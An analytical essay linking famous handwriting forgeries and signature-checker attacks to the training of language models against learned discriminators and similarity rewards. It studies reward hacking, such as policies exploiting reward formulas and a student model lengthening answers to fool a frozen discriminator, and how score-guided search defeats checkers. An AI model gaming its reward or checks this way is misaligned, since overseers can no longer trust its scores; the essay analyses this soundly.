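Generative models pose a different problem because they usually produce an image and no physical writing. Marcinowski‐Prażmowski (2025), in *Generative‐adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures*, trained a generator against a discriminator to produce signatures from a few examples. The generated signatures showed enough differences to be rejected under traditional examination, but mostly because the image quality was poor. Later models could correct this.

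Ordinary viewers could not tell the images generated in *One-Shot Diffusion Mimicker for Handwritten Text Generation* (2024) from real handwriting. Thirty people saw 30 examples of real handwriting, then classified further images as real or generated. They were right in 49.05% of 1,800 answers, no better than guessing. Trained examiners might have done better, but they too would have had only the image, with no groove or ink to examine under a microscope.

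A recording from a tablet would restore some evidence of movement, but software can synthesize such recordings too. *SynSig2Vec* (2019) represents the pen's velocity during a signature as a sum of overlapping pulses, one for each stroke, and varies those pulses to create new signatures. It did this to train software to verify signatures, and did not test whether examiners could recognize the synthetic recordings. In June 2025, OSAC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures and the effect on handwriting examinations* stated that nobody had yet studied whether examiners could tell even generated images from natural handwriting, and ranked this as a high research priority.

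## Three forgeries that passed handwriting comparison

Experts accepted the Hitler diaries, Clifford Irving's Howard Hughes letters and Mark Hofmann's historical documents before investigators exposed them as forgeries. In all three cases, the decisive evidence was something other than the handwriting. In two of them, the examiners' reference samples included the forger's work.

### The Hitler diaries

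Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia, forged about sixty volumes of Hitler diaries, which the West German magazine *Stern* bought through its reporter Gerd Heidemann. *Stern* commissioned handwriting comparisons in April 1982, a year before it announced the diaries. *Selling Hitler* (Robert Harris, 1986) reports that, to protect the secret, the magazine cut one page out of a volume and did not tell the examiners it came from a diary. The page was a statement about the flight of Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, to Scotland. *Stern* also submitted other papers, which Kujau had also forged.

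| Examiner | Questioned writing | Known writing | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordway Hilton, retired from the New York police | Hess page and a telegram to the Hungarian ruler, Horthy | Three genuine items and four forged by Kujau | Hitler wrote both |
| Max Frei-Sulzer, former head of forensics for the Zurich police | The same two documents | Genuine writing from the Federal Archives and the same four forgeries | "No doubt" that Hitler wrote both |
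| Huebner, a police examiner in Rhineland-Palatinate | Photocopy of the Hess page and three other documents | Five genuine documents | "Highly probable" for the Hess page, close to certain for the others |

Hilton's four forged samples, a note promoting a general and three signed photographs, came from Heidemann's private collection. Hilton cited them as evidence that the signature on the Horthy telegram was typical of Hitler's signatures from 1940. The signatures matched because Kujau had forged both the telegram and the samples.

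But Hilton also wrongly concluded that one person had written all seven known samples. Under the microscope, he had noticed that the cross-stroke of the A in "Adolf" slanted downward in the genuine samples and was horizontal in the forged ones. The forged samples were dated at least four years later, and signatures often change over time, so he gave the difference little weight, treating it as one writer's natural variation.

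Contamination can't explain the whole failure, because Huebner had only genuine samples and still accepted the forgeries. Harris suggests that Huebner rushed the job, which was a low priority for him. Huebner also had little writing to work with, and only a photocopy of the longest document. Frei-Sulzer took two months, saw original Hitler documents at the Federal Archives and listed fourteen characteristics of the handwriting, but he specialized in biological traces.

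*Stern* applied these opinions to far more material than the examiners had seen. *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983) reports that the head of the Federal Archives said his office had pronounced eight documents genuine, only one of which appeared to come from the diaries. In July 1982, the archives sent documents to the federal police for paper and ink tests, but the laboratory was busy and *Stern*, reassured by the opinions, saw no reason to hurry.

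The Federal Archives exposed the Hitler diaries as forgeries in May 1983, after *Stern* had begun publishing them. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* (1983) reported that specialists had analyzed the paper, covers, bindings, labels and glue of three volumes. The archives' president said that much of the text came from a book published in 1962. Harris adds that the materials contained postwar chemicals.

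Once the diaries were under suspicion, experts found many errors in the handwriting. Hensher's *Hitler's Handwriting* (2012) quotes the handwriting expert Kenneth Rendell, who found that the capitals E, H and K in one volume differed strikingly from Hitler's. EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax* mentions weaker strokes and lines that didn't drop at the end as Hitler's did.

The experts agreed less about how the pen had moved. Time reported that the autograph dealer Charles Hamilton judged the writing too consistent and too smooth, but Time's *Hitler's Diaries* quoted him as saying that the letters shook as if someone had drawn them. Harris describes Kujau as a fluent forger whose writing lacked the tremor of slow copying.

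### The Howard Hughes letters

In 1971, the novelist Clifford Irving persuaded the publisher McGraw-Hill that the reclusive billionaire Howard Hughes had agreed to tell him his life story. Irving supported the claim with letters and other documents he had forged in Hughes's handwriting. Osborn Associates, a well-known New York firm of handwriting examiners, matched the writing to samples of Hughes's going back to 1936, according to Time's *Rashomon, Starring Howard Hughes*. There is no sign that Irving had tampered with these samples.

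Harris reports that the firm said forging the whole body of material would have been "beyond human ability". Another analyst put the odds in favor of authenticity at a million to one, but had no sound way to calculate them without reliable statistics on handwriting features.

The argument from quantity is weak because extra pages can be easy to forge. Irving could imitate Hughes's handwriting almost as fast as he wrote in his own, and he later remarked that anyone who could forge one page could forge a book. Quantity is even weaker evidence of authenticity when the imitator may be a language model, which can produce a thousand pages about as easily as one.

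Hughes helped expose the hoax by denouncing it over a speakerphone to reporters who knew his voice. Time reported that Irving's text also contained an incident that could only have come from Noah Dietrich, a former Hughes aide who had not spoken to Irving. Detectives joined the investigation, and Irving and his wife confessed.

Private details had made the book more convincing. The newspaper article *Intriguing questions about Hughes book* (1972) describes how a reporter read one anecdote to Perry Lieber, who had worked for Hughes on and off for about 25 years. Lieber was shaken because nobody had published the story. Such details were good evidence that Irving had a source close to Hughes, but not that Hughes himself was the source.

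Harris argues that commercial pressure contributed to the mistakes in both cases. Clients want a definite answer, and both publishers wanted support against skeptics, so they showed the examiners only a fraction of the material. The examiners gave much stronger opinions than the evidence justified, though Irving's claim that experts gave clients the answer they expected nine times out of ten is only a forger's boast.

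### Mark Hofmann's historical documents

Mark Hofmann, a dealer in Salt Lake City, sold forged documents about early Mormon history to the Mormon Church and private collectors. Historians had noted how well the documents fitted their context. The forgeries also fooled the FBI's laboratory, according to an interview that George Throckmorton, a Utah document examiner who helped solve the case, gave to Gospel Tangents. His claim is a recollection, not a laboratory report.

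Police began investigating after bombs killed two people in October 1985. Throckmorton and William Flynn, his counterpart in Arizona, then examined Hofmann's documents. *The Mormon Documents' Day in Court* (Sillitoe, 1986) describes their testimony at a preliminary hearing. They could often reach no conclusion about the handwriting, even on documents they considered forged. Flynn could not judge the handwriting attributed to the clerk Thomas Bullock because Bullock had used several styles. Flynn practiced Bullock's handwriting and was satisfied with the results, although he called himself "not a very good writer".

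On many of Hofmann's documents, the surface of the ink had cracked in a way visible only under a microscope, and on some the ink had also run in one direction. Neither examiner knew of cracking as a sign of forgery, and they said a few examples might not have alarmed them. But Flynn eventually examined 461 nineteenth-century documents, and every one with cracked ink had come from Hofmann.

Flynn then tried to reproduce the cracks. He made iron gall ink, a traditional ink based on tannins and iron salts, and treated it with chemicals. Sodium hydroxide made the ink look old by turning it rust-colored, but did not crack it. When Flynn added sugar or gum arabic, as nineteenth-century ink makers had done to give ink body, the treated ink cracked just like Hofmann's. The ink also ran in one direction if the page was upright while still wet with ammonia.

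Throckmorton tested an innocent explanation, that somebody had damaged the ink while trying to preserve the documents. Washing, bleaching and deacidifying samples sometimes removed ink, but caused neither the cracks nor the one-way running. *The Forgery Murders* (Plummer, 1995) describes how Throckmorton also set out to make ink from a 200-year-old recipe.

Hofmann's lawyer objected that nobody had used cracked ink as a test of forgery in court before, and Flynn agreed that he knew of no precedent. The experiments and the large comparison set answered this objection well, but they did not show that ink without cracks was genuine. Hofmann's first major find, a sheet of characters that Joseph Smith had supposedly copied from gold plates, had no cracks in its ink. Flynn explained that this ink contained no sugar or gum, and he relied on other evidence, including scorch marks from artificial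 aging. According to FAIR, Throckmorton has since cautioned that document examination often cannot be reduced to simple tests like cracked ink. Hofmann pleaded guilty in January 1987.

A test of this kind may also stop working once forgers know about it. A 1992 message on the Conservation DistList, a mailing list for conservators, discusses a different test, which dated metallic ink to within about 30 years. According to the message, the test was conclusive on Hofmann's forgeries because it was so new, but a forensic specialist had since found a way to make a forgery pass it.

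### When the reference contains forgeries

Hofmann's case contains a clearer example of contamination than Hilton's mistake. One of Hofmann's best-known forgeries was a letter supposedly by Martin Harris, an early follower of Joseph Smith. There was no other long sample of Harris's handwriting to compare it with. Shortly before the bombings, Hofmann traded the Church a prayer book that had belonged to the Harris family. A verse in the back appeared to be in the same handwriting as the letter.

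Flynn testified that the handwriting of the verse matched that of the letter. But a previous owner of the book testified that it contained no verse when she owned it, and Throckmorton found that the page appeared to have been inserted.

A handwriting comparison can only show that the same person wrote both samples. The writer's name comes from the label on the known sample. If the label is wrong, a correct comparison leads to a false conclusion, and a more skilled examiner will reach that conclusion with more confidence. A second examiner would catch most ordinary false positives, but not this error if both examiners use the same known samples.

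The same problem arises when a reference corpus contains outputs of the kind it is meant to screen out. Let $p$ be the distribution of genuine examples, $r$ the distribution of forgeries and $\varepsilon$ the share of forgeries in the corpus. The discriminator then learns to recognize the mixture

$$\tilde p(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(x) + \varepsilon\, r(x).$$

Suppose $p$ and $r$ have no outputs in common and the discriminator is perfect. Under the ratio reward, $\log(\tilde p/q)$, a policy that produces only faithful copies of genuine examples receives $\log(1-\varepsilon)$ on average, while one that produces only forgeries, in the proportions of $r$, receives $\log\varepsilon$.

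| Share of forgeries in the corpus | Reward for genuine style only | Reward for forged style only | Share of forgeries in the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | minus infinity | 0% |
| 4% | −0.04 | −3.22 | 4% |
| 57%, as in Hilton's known samples | −0.85 | −0.56 | 57% |

In the last row, which counts Hilton's seven samples equally, a policy earns more by imitating only Kujau than by imitating only Hitler. More training would not correct this, because the discriminator already fits its corpus accurately. Contamination can do even more damage when the score depends on the closest match in the corpus, because a copy of a single forged example then gets the maximum score.

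A low overall share of forgeries can also hide a high share in one category. The historians Eberhard Jäckel and Axel Kuhn included 76 of Kujau's forgeries in a scholarly edition of Hitler's writings. Jäckel, Kuhn and Weiß (1984) report that the forgeries filled less than 4% of the edition. But every known poem in Hitler's supposed handwriting came from the collection of one of Kujau's customers. Anyone checking a newly discovered "Hitler poem" against these poems would have been comparing it with Kujau's work.

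A developer who uses recent web pages as examples of human writing faces a similar risk, because language models wrote some of that text. If models wrote most of the product reviews in the corpus, for example, a discriminator would learn to accept machine-written reviews even if people wrote most of the corpus as a whole.

Filtering the corpus by how closely each document resembles the others could leave the forgeries in place, since they resemble one another. Jäckel, Kuhn and Weiß relied first on where the documents came from. After Kujau confessed, they presumed that everything in the edition from that customer's collection was forged unless someone proved otherwise. They then looked for independent signs such as tea stains, stick-on letters and text copied from books published after the document's supposed date.

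These signs left ten documents unresolved. The researchers rejected them too, partly because of their handwriting, though several were dated 1919, and no authenticated Hitler handwriting survives from that year. Rejecting everything from a suspect source could discard genuine examples, but it doesn't require a checker that can already recognize the forgeries. A developer could similarly use only text known to predate language models, but the reference would then leave out more recent writing.

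### How often forgeries pass

One successful forgery disproves the claim that nobody could fool an experienced examiner. The three cases show that a forgery can succeed through contaminated samples, a fluent imitation, or convincing materials combined with handwriting that examiners find inconclusive. Harris and Hensher go further and treat the Hitler diaries as evidence against forensic handwriting analysis in general, but three opinions on one forger's work cannot establish an error rate.

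Even a complete list of exposed forgeries could not show how often examiners accept forgeries, because nobody can count those that remain undetected. Suppose examiners saw 100 forgeries, accepted 50, and later learned of three of these mistakes. Their error rate would be 50%. If they had seen 10,000 forgeries and accepted 50, the rate would be 0.5%, but the same three cases would be known. Blind trials avoid this problem because the researchers know who wrote each sample.

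Exposed forgeries are also unlikely to be typical. Kujau used postwar materials and sold his work to a magazine that published it, Irving falsely claimed that a living man was cooperating with him, and Hofmann sold so many documents that examiners could find a pattern in the ink. A forger who sold a few modest letters on old paper would have been much less likely to be caught. Jäckel, Kuhn and Weiß say that Kujau apparently supplied other private collectors too, on a scale not yet known, and that some of his forgeries may have reached libraries and research collections. If so, examiners could use them as known samples of Hitler's handwriting.

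## Forgers tested against automatic handwriting checkers

An automatic handwriting checker is a program that judges whether a sample came from a particular person. Researchers can test the same checker against many kinds of forger. They can also tell forgers their score after each attempt, which isn't possible in most trials with examiners. Error rates depend heavily on the attacker. In the most detailed comparison, one checker's error rate was 5.5% against people who weren't trying to imitate anyone and 27.4% against a simple attacking program.

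### How a checker reaches a decision

Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti made that comparison in *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006). Their system checked handwritten passphrases, which could unlock an account or generate an encryption key. It used a tablet's recording of the pen to calculate 36 features, each a number describing one aspect of the writing. Fifteen mainly describe shape, such as the width of the phrase or the area inside its loops, and the other 21 mainly describe movement, such as total writing time and median speed.

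The user first writes the phrase several times. For each feature $j$, the program finds the lowest value $l_j$ and the highest value $h_j$ in these samples. It then accepts any later value $f_j$ in a slightly wider range,

$$l_j - e_j D_j < f_j < h_j + e_j D_j, \qquad D_j = h_j - l_j + 1,$$

where $e_j$ is a tolerance for natural variation. Together, these ranges form the user's template. If the user took between 2,000 and 2,400 milliseconds to write the phrase and the tolerance were 0.1, the checker would accept any time from about 1,960 to 2,440. A feature outside its range counts as an error, and the checker accepts the sample if the number of errors is no higher than a threshold. Many other checkers calculate an overall match score instead and accept samples that score above a threshold.

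A more lenient threshold accepts more genuine samples, but also more forgeries. Researchers often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, which is lower for better checkers. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of forgeries accepted equals the share of genuine samples rejected.

### One checker against different forgers

Ballard and colleagues collected 11,038 samples from 50 people over two months and measured the equal error rate for several kinds of attack:

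| Source of the attempts | Information about the target's writing | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's natural writing | None | 5.5% |
| Untrained forgers | A still image of the phrase | 6.0% |
| Untrained forgers | A real-time replay of the phrase | 7.9% |
| Nine selected and trained forgers | A real-time replay of the phrase | 20.6% |
| A program | Recordings of other phrases | 27.4% |

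At the time, most studies tested checkers only with the first kind of attempt or with forgers of unknown ability. Tested that way, this checker looked nearly four times as accurate as it was against the trained forgers.

The equal error rates understate the problem, because each one applies only if the operator has adjusted the threshold to suit that attack. The two error rates were equal at a threshold of seven errors for untrained forgers with a replay, four for the trained forgers and three for the program. Tightening the threshold also made the checker reject more genuine samples, from 7.9% at seven errors to 20.6% at four and 27.4% at three.

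An operator who had tested the checker only on untrained forgers might have left the threshold at seven. At that setting, the forgers' acceptance rate rose after training by 47 percentage points for handwriting that mixes joined and separate letters, 34 points for block letters and 18 points for cursive. So at least 47% of the trained forgeries of mixed handwriting passed, although the error rate in the earlier test was 7.9%.

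The trained forgers had several advantages besides training. The researchers chose people who had already forged better than average and assigned each the handwriting style they imitated best. The forgers could make as many attempts as they liked and submit their favorite. The researchers also directed 60% of the forgeries at the ten easiest targets, but correcting for this lowered the equal error rate only to 20.0%.

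The same nine people improved between the two rounds, so selection alone can't explain the result. If some had been chosen because they got lucky in the first round, they would normally have done worse in the second. The nine improved with less than two hours of training and effort.

A companion paper, *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics* (Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose, 2006), reports that the forgers achieved this without learning whether any attempt would pass. They could only replay their attempts and compare them with the target. One forger wrote a single phrase 106 times before being satisfied.

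At some thresholds, the natural writing of people with a similar style passed the checker more often than deliberate copies by untrained forgers. Ballard and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the forgery made the copyists' writing unnatural. More than half of the checker's features measure movement, so a fluent writer with slightly different letters could do better than a careful copyist.

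### A checker tuned to weak forgers

The researchers selected the 36 features from 144 candidates. For each candidate, they measured the share of genuine samples that missed the accepted range, $r$, and the share of forgeries that missed it, $a$. They then calculated a quality score,

$$Q = \frac{a-r+1}{2}.$$

A feature that genuine writers always match and forgers always miss scores 1. Total writing time scored highest, at 0.87, which means forgers missed it 74 percentage points more often than genuine writers did. The movement features scored between 0.68 and 0.87 and the shape features between 0.60 and 0.81, so movement was generally harder to forge, though the ranges overlap.

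These scores came from untrained forgers who had seen a replay. The companion paper compares the selected features with an older set of 24, using a slightly different test procedure:

| Source of the forgeries | Older features | Selected features | Reduction in equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained forgers with a still image | 8.6% | 6.8% | 21% |
| Untrained forgers with a replay | 12.8% | 8.2% | 36% |
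| Trained forgers | 23.2% | 20.1% | 13% |
| A program using still images | 18.6% | 17.2% | 8% |

The checker improved most against untrained forgeries, the kind the researchers had used to select its features, and much less against stronger attacks. A developer who measured progress only on untrained forgeries would therefore have overestimated how much the checker's security had improved.

### Forgeries assembled from genuine writing

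The program in the first study built each forgery from letters and short groups of letters, averaging 1.64 characters, that the target had written in other phrases. It set the spacing and timing between these pieces according to the habits of people with a similar style. It used only about seven of the target's samples per forgery and received no scores from the checker. The researchers did not pick out its best attempts, so a more selective attacker could have done better.

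The forged phrase was assembled from older recordings of the target's own pen movements, but nobody had written it as a whole. The checker measured movement, but it could not distinguish a convincing assembly from a recording of somebody writing the phrase.

In the companion study, the program had only still images of the target's handwriting. People traced the letters to recover the likely order of the strokes, and the program estimated the pen's speed from other writers' habits. The equal error rate was 17.2% for the program and 20.1% for the trained forgers in the same test, so typical movements were almost as effective as a trained person's imitation. The program forged some writers' handwriting easily and others' hardly at all, perhaps because some people move the pen in a more typical way.

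No forensic examiners judged these forgeries, so the results don't show how well examiners would have done. In a follow-up study, *Forgery Quality and Its Implications for Behavioral Biometric Security*, Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose (2007) concluded that most people are poor judges of whether handwriting is authentic. That conclusion may not apply to examiners, who usually detect simulations better than laypeople do.

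### Forgers who see a score

The closest human parallel to training on a similarity reward is a small experiment in *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy* (Belem de Oliveira and Guest, 2015). Nine people each gave six genuine signatures to a commercial checker. Ten assessors sorted the nine people's signatures by how hard they looked to forge, into three simple, three medium and three complex ones.

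Fifteen forgers each copied two signatures from every group, one shown at normal size and one enlarged. They saw only an image of each signature and could study it for as long as they liked. After each attempt, the checker gave them a match score from 0 to 100 based on shape and movement, which they then tried to improve. They were meant to make five attempts at each signature, but the results for the medium group cover only four.

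On simple signatures, most forgers' scores rose over the five attempts. Average scores stayed roughly flat on medium signatures, and were lower and changed irregularly on complex ones. Signatures with a shorter pen path were usually easier to forge. Enlarging the image helped with two of the three simple signatures but made results worse for the medium ones. Most attempts in all three groups scored below 80.

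Belem de Oliveira and Guest interpret the low scores as evidence that such checkers can resist unskilled forgers. A threshold of 80 would have stopped most of these attempts. But they do not report how genuine signatures scored, so it is unclear how many genuine signatures it would also have rejected.

The experiment also can't show that the scores caused the improvement on simple signatures. No comparison group practiced without scores, so the forgers might have improved anyway. Only five people forged each signature at each size. Everyone also forged the simple signatures first and the complex ones last, so tiredness may have hidden some learning on the complex ones.

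Even if the scores did help, the forgers had little chance to use them. Each forger received about 28 scores in total and at most five for any one signature, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored outputs. A single score also doesn't show whether the speed, the proportions or something else was wrong. A person can't easily find the cause, because no one can repeat an attempt exactly and change just one feature. The lack of consistent improvement on medium and complex signatures is therefore weak evidence that a checker would withstand an optimizer.

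### Search guided by match scores

A program can use the scores much more systematically. In hill climbing, it starts with a guess, tries variations and keeps those that score higher. Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues tested such a search against a signature checker in *Hill-Climbing Attack Based on the Uphill Simplex Algorithm* (2011), using databases of 330 and 400 people. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded. Jordan Bird's *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification* (2022) cites an earlier search of this type that succeeded 95% of the time.

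Bird also cites work in which synthetic signatures got past a checker by brute force at most 0.04% of the time. If that is the chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 7,500 attempts for a 95% chance of success. The studies used different methods and perhaps different checkers, so the contrast only roughly indicates how much the scores help.

The search by Gomez-Barrero and colleagues adjusted an estimate of the target's template, so it only had to find a set of feature values that the checker would accept, without anyone producing a signature that had them. A policy has to produce a complete output before it gets a reward, so it might be unable to reach some high-scoring combinations of features. The result still shows that a checker's score can contain enough information for a search to get past the checker, even if the same checker stops most human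 forgers.

Ballard and colleagues knew of this kind of attack but did not test it, because they considered it "clearly unrealistic" to assume that a system would reveal how close an attempt had come. This is reasonable for a login screen, which can report only success or failure and lock the account after a few attempts. In training, however, the developer deliberately gives the optimizer a score for every output and does not limit failed attempts. The attack they left out is therefore a better model of a similarity reward than the ones they tested.

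One way to hinder a search is to report the score less precisely. Galbally (2009), in *Vulnerabilities and Attack Protection in Security Systems Based on Biometric Recognition*, studied this defense for one biometric system. For signatures, Galbally compared the features that gave the most accurate checker with those that best resisted attack. The two sets can differ, because a feature can separate ordinary forgeries from genuine signatures and still be easy for a search to match.

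A verifier that returns only 1 or 0 gives the least precise score possible, and a search gets no guidance from it until an attempt passes. Less precise scores may therefore slow training on bad outputs without preventing it, and they make it harder for the policy to learn from good ones.

### Current checkers and generated signatures

Checkers have improved since 2006. *GAFSV-Net* (2026) reports an equal error rate for skilled forgeries of 2.97% in the BiosecurID signature collection and 5.57% in MCYT. When the attempts were other people's ordinary signatures, the rate was at most 3.78% in every collection tested. The skilled forgers reproduced the general path of the pen but missed finer changes in pressure and direction.

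These rates are for a fixed set of old forgeries. Researchers published MCYT in 2003 and BiosecurID in 2009, so the forgers could not have practiced against a checker from 2026. The results show that the new checker is good at rejecting those forgeries, but they don't show how it would perform against forgers who could adapt to it.

A forgery can pass even if it only partly resembles the template. *Self-Supervised Diffusion Models for Handwritten Signature Verification via Ruin Reconstruction* (2026) found that the forgeries its checker accepted often matched the template in local patterns, such as the slant of the strokes in Hindi signatures. The checker also rejected some genuine signatures that differed from the template in slant, proportions or the way the strokes joined.

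Generated signatures can defeat checkers that do well on human forgeries. In *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)*, Amjad, Goeller and colleagues (2024) trained a generator against a discriminator, then tried its signatures on four separate checkers. These checkers had classified 89% to 99% of signatures correctly in ordinary tests, but they accepted forgeries from the best version of the generator as genuine in 91% to 100% of tests. Forgeries from a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, passed in only 18% to 34%.

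The BISGAN result probably exaggerates the danger. Amjad and colleagues trained the checkers on the same collections as the generator, and acknowledge that these collections were small for the purpose. They also report generating only ten forgeries for the test. Ten images tested once can't produce a rate such as 96.25%, and they don't explain how they calculated it. However, the generator had not trained against these four checkers, so it succeeded without using their scores.

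Giazitzis, Diaz and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in SigmML, a recent image-based checker. They used a program to make synthetic duplicates of signatures, with a quality control step that accounted for the natural variation in each writer's signature, which an exact copy lacks. The duplicates harmed the checker's performance more than twice as much as skilled human forgeries did.

Imitating a particular person's general handwriting seems harder than producing something that looks human. In *InkShield*, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave generated handwriting to two programs that identify writers. On average, the programs ranked the imitated person first for only 11.94% of the samples and among the top five for 36.52%. This test is stricter than most signature checks because the imitated person has to rank above other writers, not just score above a threshold.

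Generators are also starting to produce pen strokes instead of just images. *HandwritingAgent* (2026) describes a language-model system that can imitate a person's handwriting from a few samples. The paper warns that people could use it to forge signatures, and proposes reinforcement learning for planning strokes as future work. If that work rewarded resemblance to a person's real strokes, it would directly test a similarity reward on handwriting.

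Retraining a checker on new forgeries can help it detect them. According to Amjad and colleagues, Bird found that signatures from robots and a generator often fooled a checker, but did so less often after the checker had trained on examples of them. Amjad and colleagues warn that adding their generated signatures to a checker's training data would make the checker easier to deceive, though they report no experiment on this. Both claims can be true if the labels differ, because a checker learns to reject forgeries labeled as forgeries, while forgeries labeled as genuine contaminate its reference samples.

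## Training against a learned discriminator

Developers can keep retraining a discriminator on the policy's latest outputs while the policy learns from the discriminator's scores. In one experiment with language models, this prevented a form of reward hacking that appeared when the discriminator stayed fixed. But retraining can correct only for differences that appear in the discriminator's training data and that it can detect.

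### The training loop

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), adapting the generator and discriminator of Goodfellow and colleagues to reinforcement learning. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy produces new outputs. For a robot, an output is a series of situations and the actions taken in them. For a language model, it is an answer to a prompt.
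2. The discriminator trains on these outputs and on reference examples, learning to tell them apart.
3. The discriminator scores the policy's outputs, and a formula turns the scores into rewards.
4. The optimizer makes the outputs with high rewards more likely.

The next round starts with outputs from the updated policy. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) adds that Ho and Ermon's version includes a term for the variety of the policy's actions.

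The method needs few expert examples, but the policy must practice a great deal. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that 200 recorded steps from four expert demonstrations were enough to learn a reward for most of the standard simulated robot tasks. The policy could need as many as 25 million steps of its own to learn from that reward.

### Rewards for longer or shorter runs

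A robot policy collects a reward at every step, so its total depends on the number of steps as well as on how much they look like the expert's. $D$ is still the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the reference, which here is the expert. Ho and Ermon used the opposite convention. The policy can gain by prolonging a run if the reward is $-\ln(1-D)$, which is never negative, or by ending a run early if the reward is $\ln D$, which is never positive.

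Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a task that has two positions and a goal. The expert moves from position 1 to position 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes back to position 1 once before finishing. The best possible discriminator for these two routes gives the following values:

| Step | $D$ | $-\ln(1-D)$ | $\ln D$ | $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
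| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity | minus infinity |
| 2 to goal | 2/3 | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.69 |

Suppose each reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, a common setting. Under $-\ln(1-D)$, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The step back carries no penalty and lets the policy collect the reward for the first step twice. The discriminator correctly classified the step back as something the expert never does, so the fault lies in the reward formula.

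With $\ln D$ as the reward, a policy may score higher by ending the run early. A perfect imitation of a ten-step task earns $\ln 0.5$ at each step, or about −6.9 in total. A policy that stops after one step earns more, about −4.6, even if the discriminator gives that step only a 1% chance of being the expert's.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, measured both effects in five small grid worlds. In two of them, a run could end early only if the policy completed the task. In the other three, some failures also ended it, such as touching lava or opening the wrong door. The table gives the range of success rates in each group:

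| Reward | Only success ends a run | Some failures also end a run |
|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | 0–3% | 0% |
| $\ln D$ | 100% | 83–93% |
| $\ln D$, with $D$ fixed at 0.5 | 25–100% | 0–65% |
| Learned reward for the end of a run | 83–100% | 26–76% |
| $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$ | 100% | 91–97% |

With $D$ fixed at 0.5, the reward contains no information about the expert, yet the policy solved one of the tasks every time because finishing was the quickest way to stop the penalties. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a constant positive reward on Hopper, a simulated robot that has to keep hopping without falling. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed one trained directly to copy the expert's actions. A good score on tasks like these is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned to imitate the expert.

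Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the end of a run as a state that continues forever and letting the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. Ending a run then increases the total reward only if the expert would have ended it. Orsini and colleagues tested this fix in a study of more than 500,000 trained policies. Without it, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards on tasks where run length varied, and in most of those tasks longer runs meant better performance. The fix removed that advantage.

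The repair treats all ways of ending a run alike. In one of Jena and colleagues' tasks, opening any of four doors ended the run but only the red door counted as success, and the repaired method succeeded 26% of the time. They recommend the ratio reward described earlier, $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, because it can be positive or negative. Their proof that this reward removes both biases assumes a perfect discriminator that gives equal and opposite rewards to expert and non-expert steps. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to recognize, so early in training this reward is also mostly negative and can teach the policy to end runs early.

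The sign of the reward matters less for language models when the discriminator gives one score to a complete answer, because a longer answer then doesn't collect more rewards. But a discriminator can still wrongly give long answers higher scores.

### A student trained to pass for GPT-5-Chat

Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues report such a case in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained five small open models (the students) to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat (the teacher), using the teacher's answers to about 200,000 user prompts but not its token probabilities.

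Each student first spent one pass through the data learning to reproduce the teacher's answers directly, while the discriminator learned to tell the two models apart. Adversarial training followed for two more passes. The student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's score served as its reward for GRPO. The discriminator then trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt by minimizing

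$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_T-s_S)}},$$

where $s_T$ is its score for the teacher's answer and $s_S$ its score for the student's. These scores can be any number. The loss falls as the teacher's answer scores further above the student's.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on the answers of a student that had completed only the first stage, then froze it. After about 300 steps of training against this frozen discriminator, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test prompts. The discriminator had probably seen few student answers that long, so its training had never corrected its scores for them. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, answer length stayed stable. Ye and colleagues report "no sign of reward hacking" over "thousands of training steps".

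That claim rests on a plot of answer length. The run took about 2,400 steps, but the student received no rewards from the discriminator during the first third, so the test covers about 1,600 steps, which is still more than five times as long as the frozen discriminator lasted. But the plot would not show whether the student had found a way to raise its score without writing longer answers.

Even the evidence on length is mixed. These are the average answer lengths, in tokens, on the main test prompts:

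| Student | Before training | After direct copying only | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Ye and colleagues say that adversarial training preserves a student's original answer lengths. On these prompts, however, all five students wrote longer answers than before, and their answers were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. The students trained by direct copying wrote answers of about the same length as the teacher's.

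Ye and colleagues' model selection complicates the comparison. From the saved versions of each student, they chose the one that GPT-4o rated highest among those with answers of acceptable length. This could have hidden some runaway growth in answer length. It could also have favored longer answers within the acceptable range, because GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail.

The extra length is not necessarily reward hacking. In almost all the comparisons by human raters, the adversarially trained student won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time against both the original model and the one trained by direct copying. So the students improved at something people valued, but they did not become more like GPT-5-Chat in every respect.

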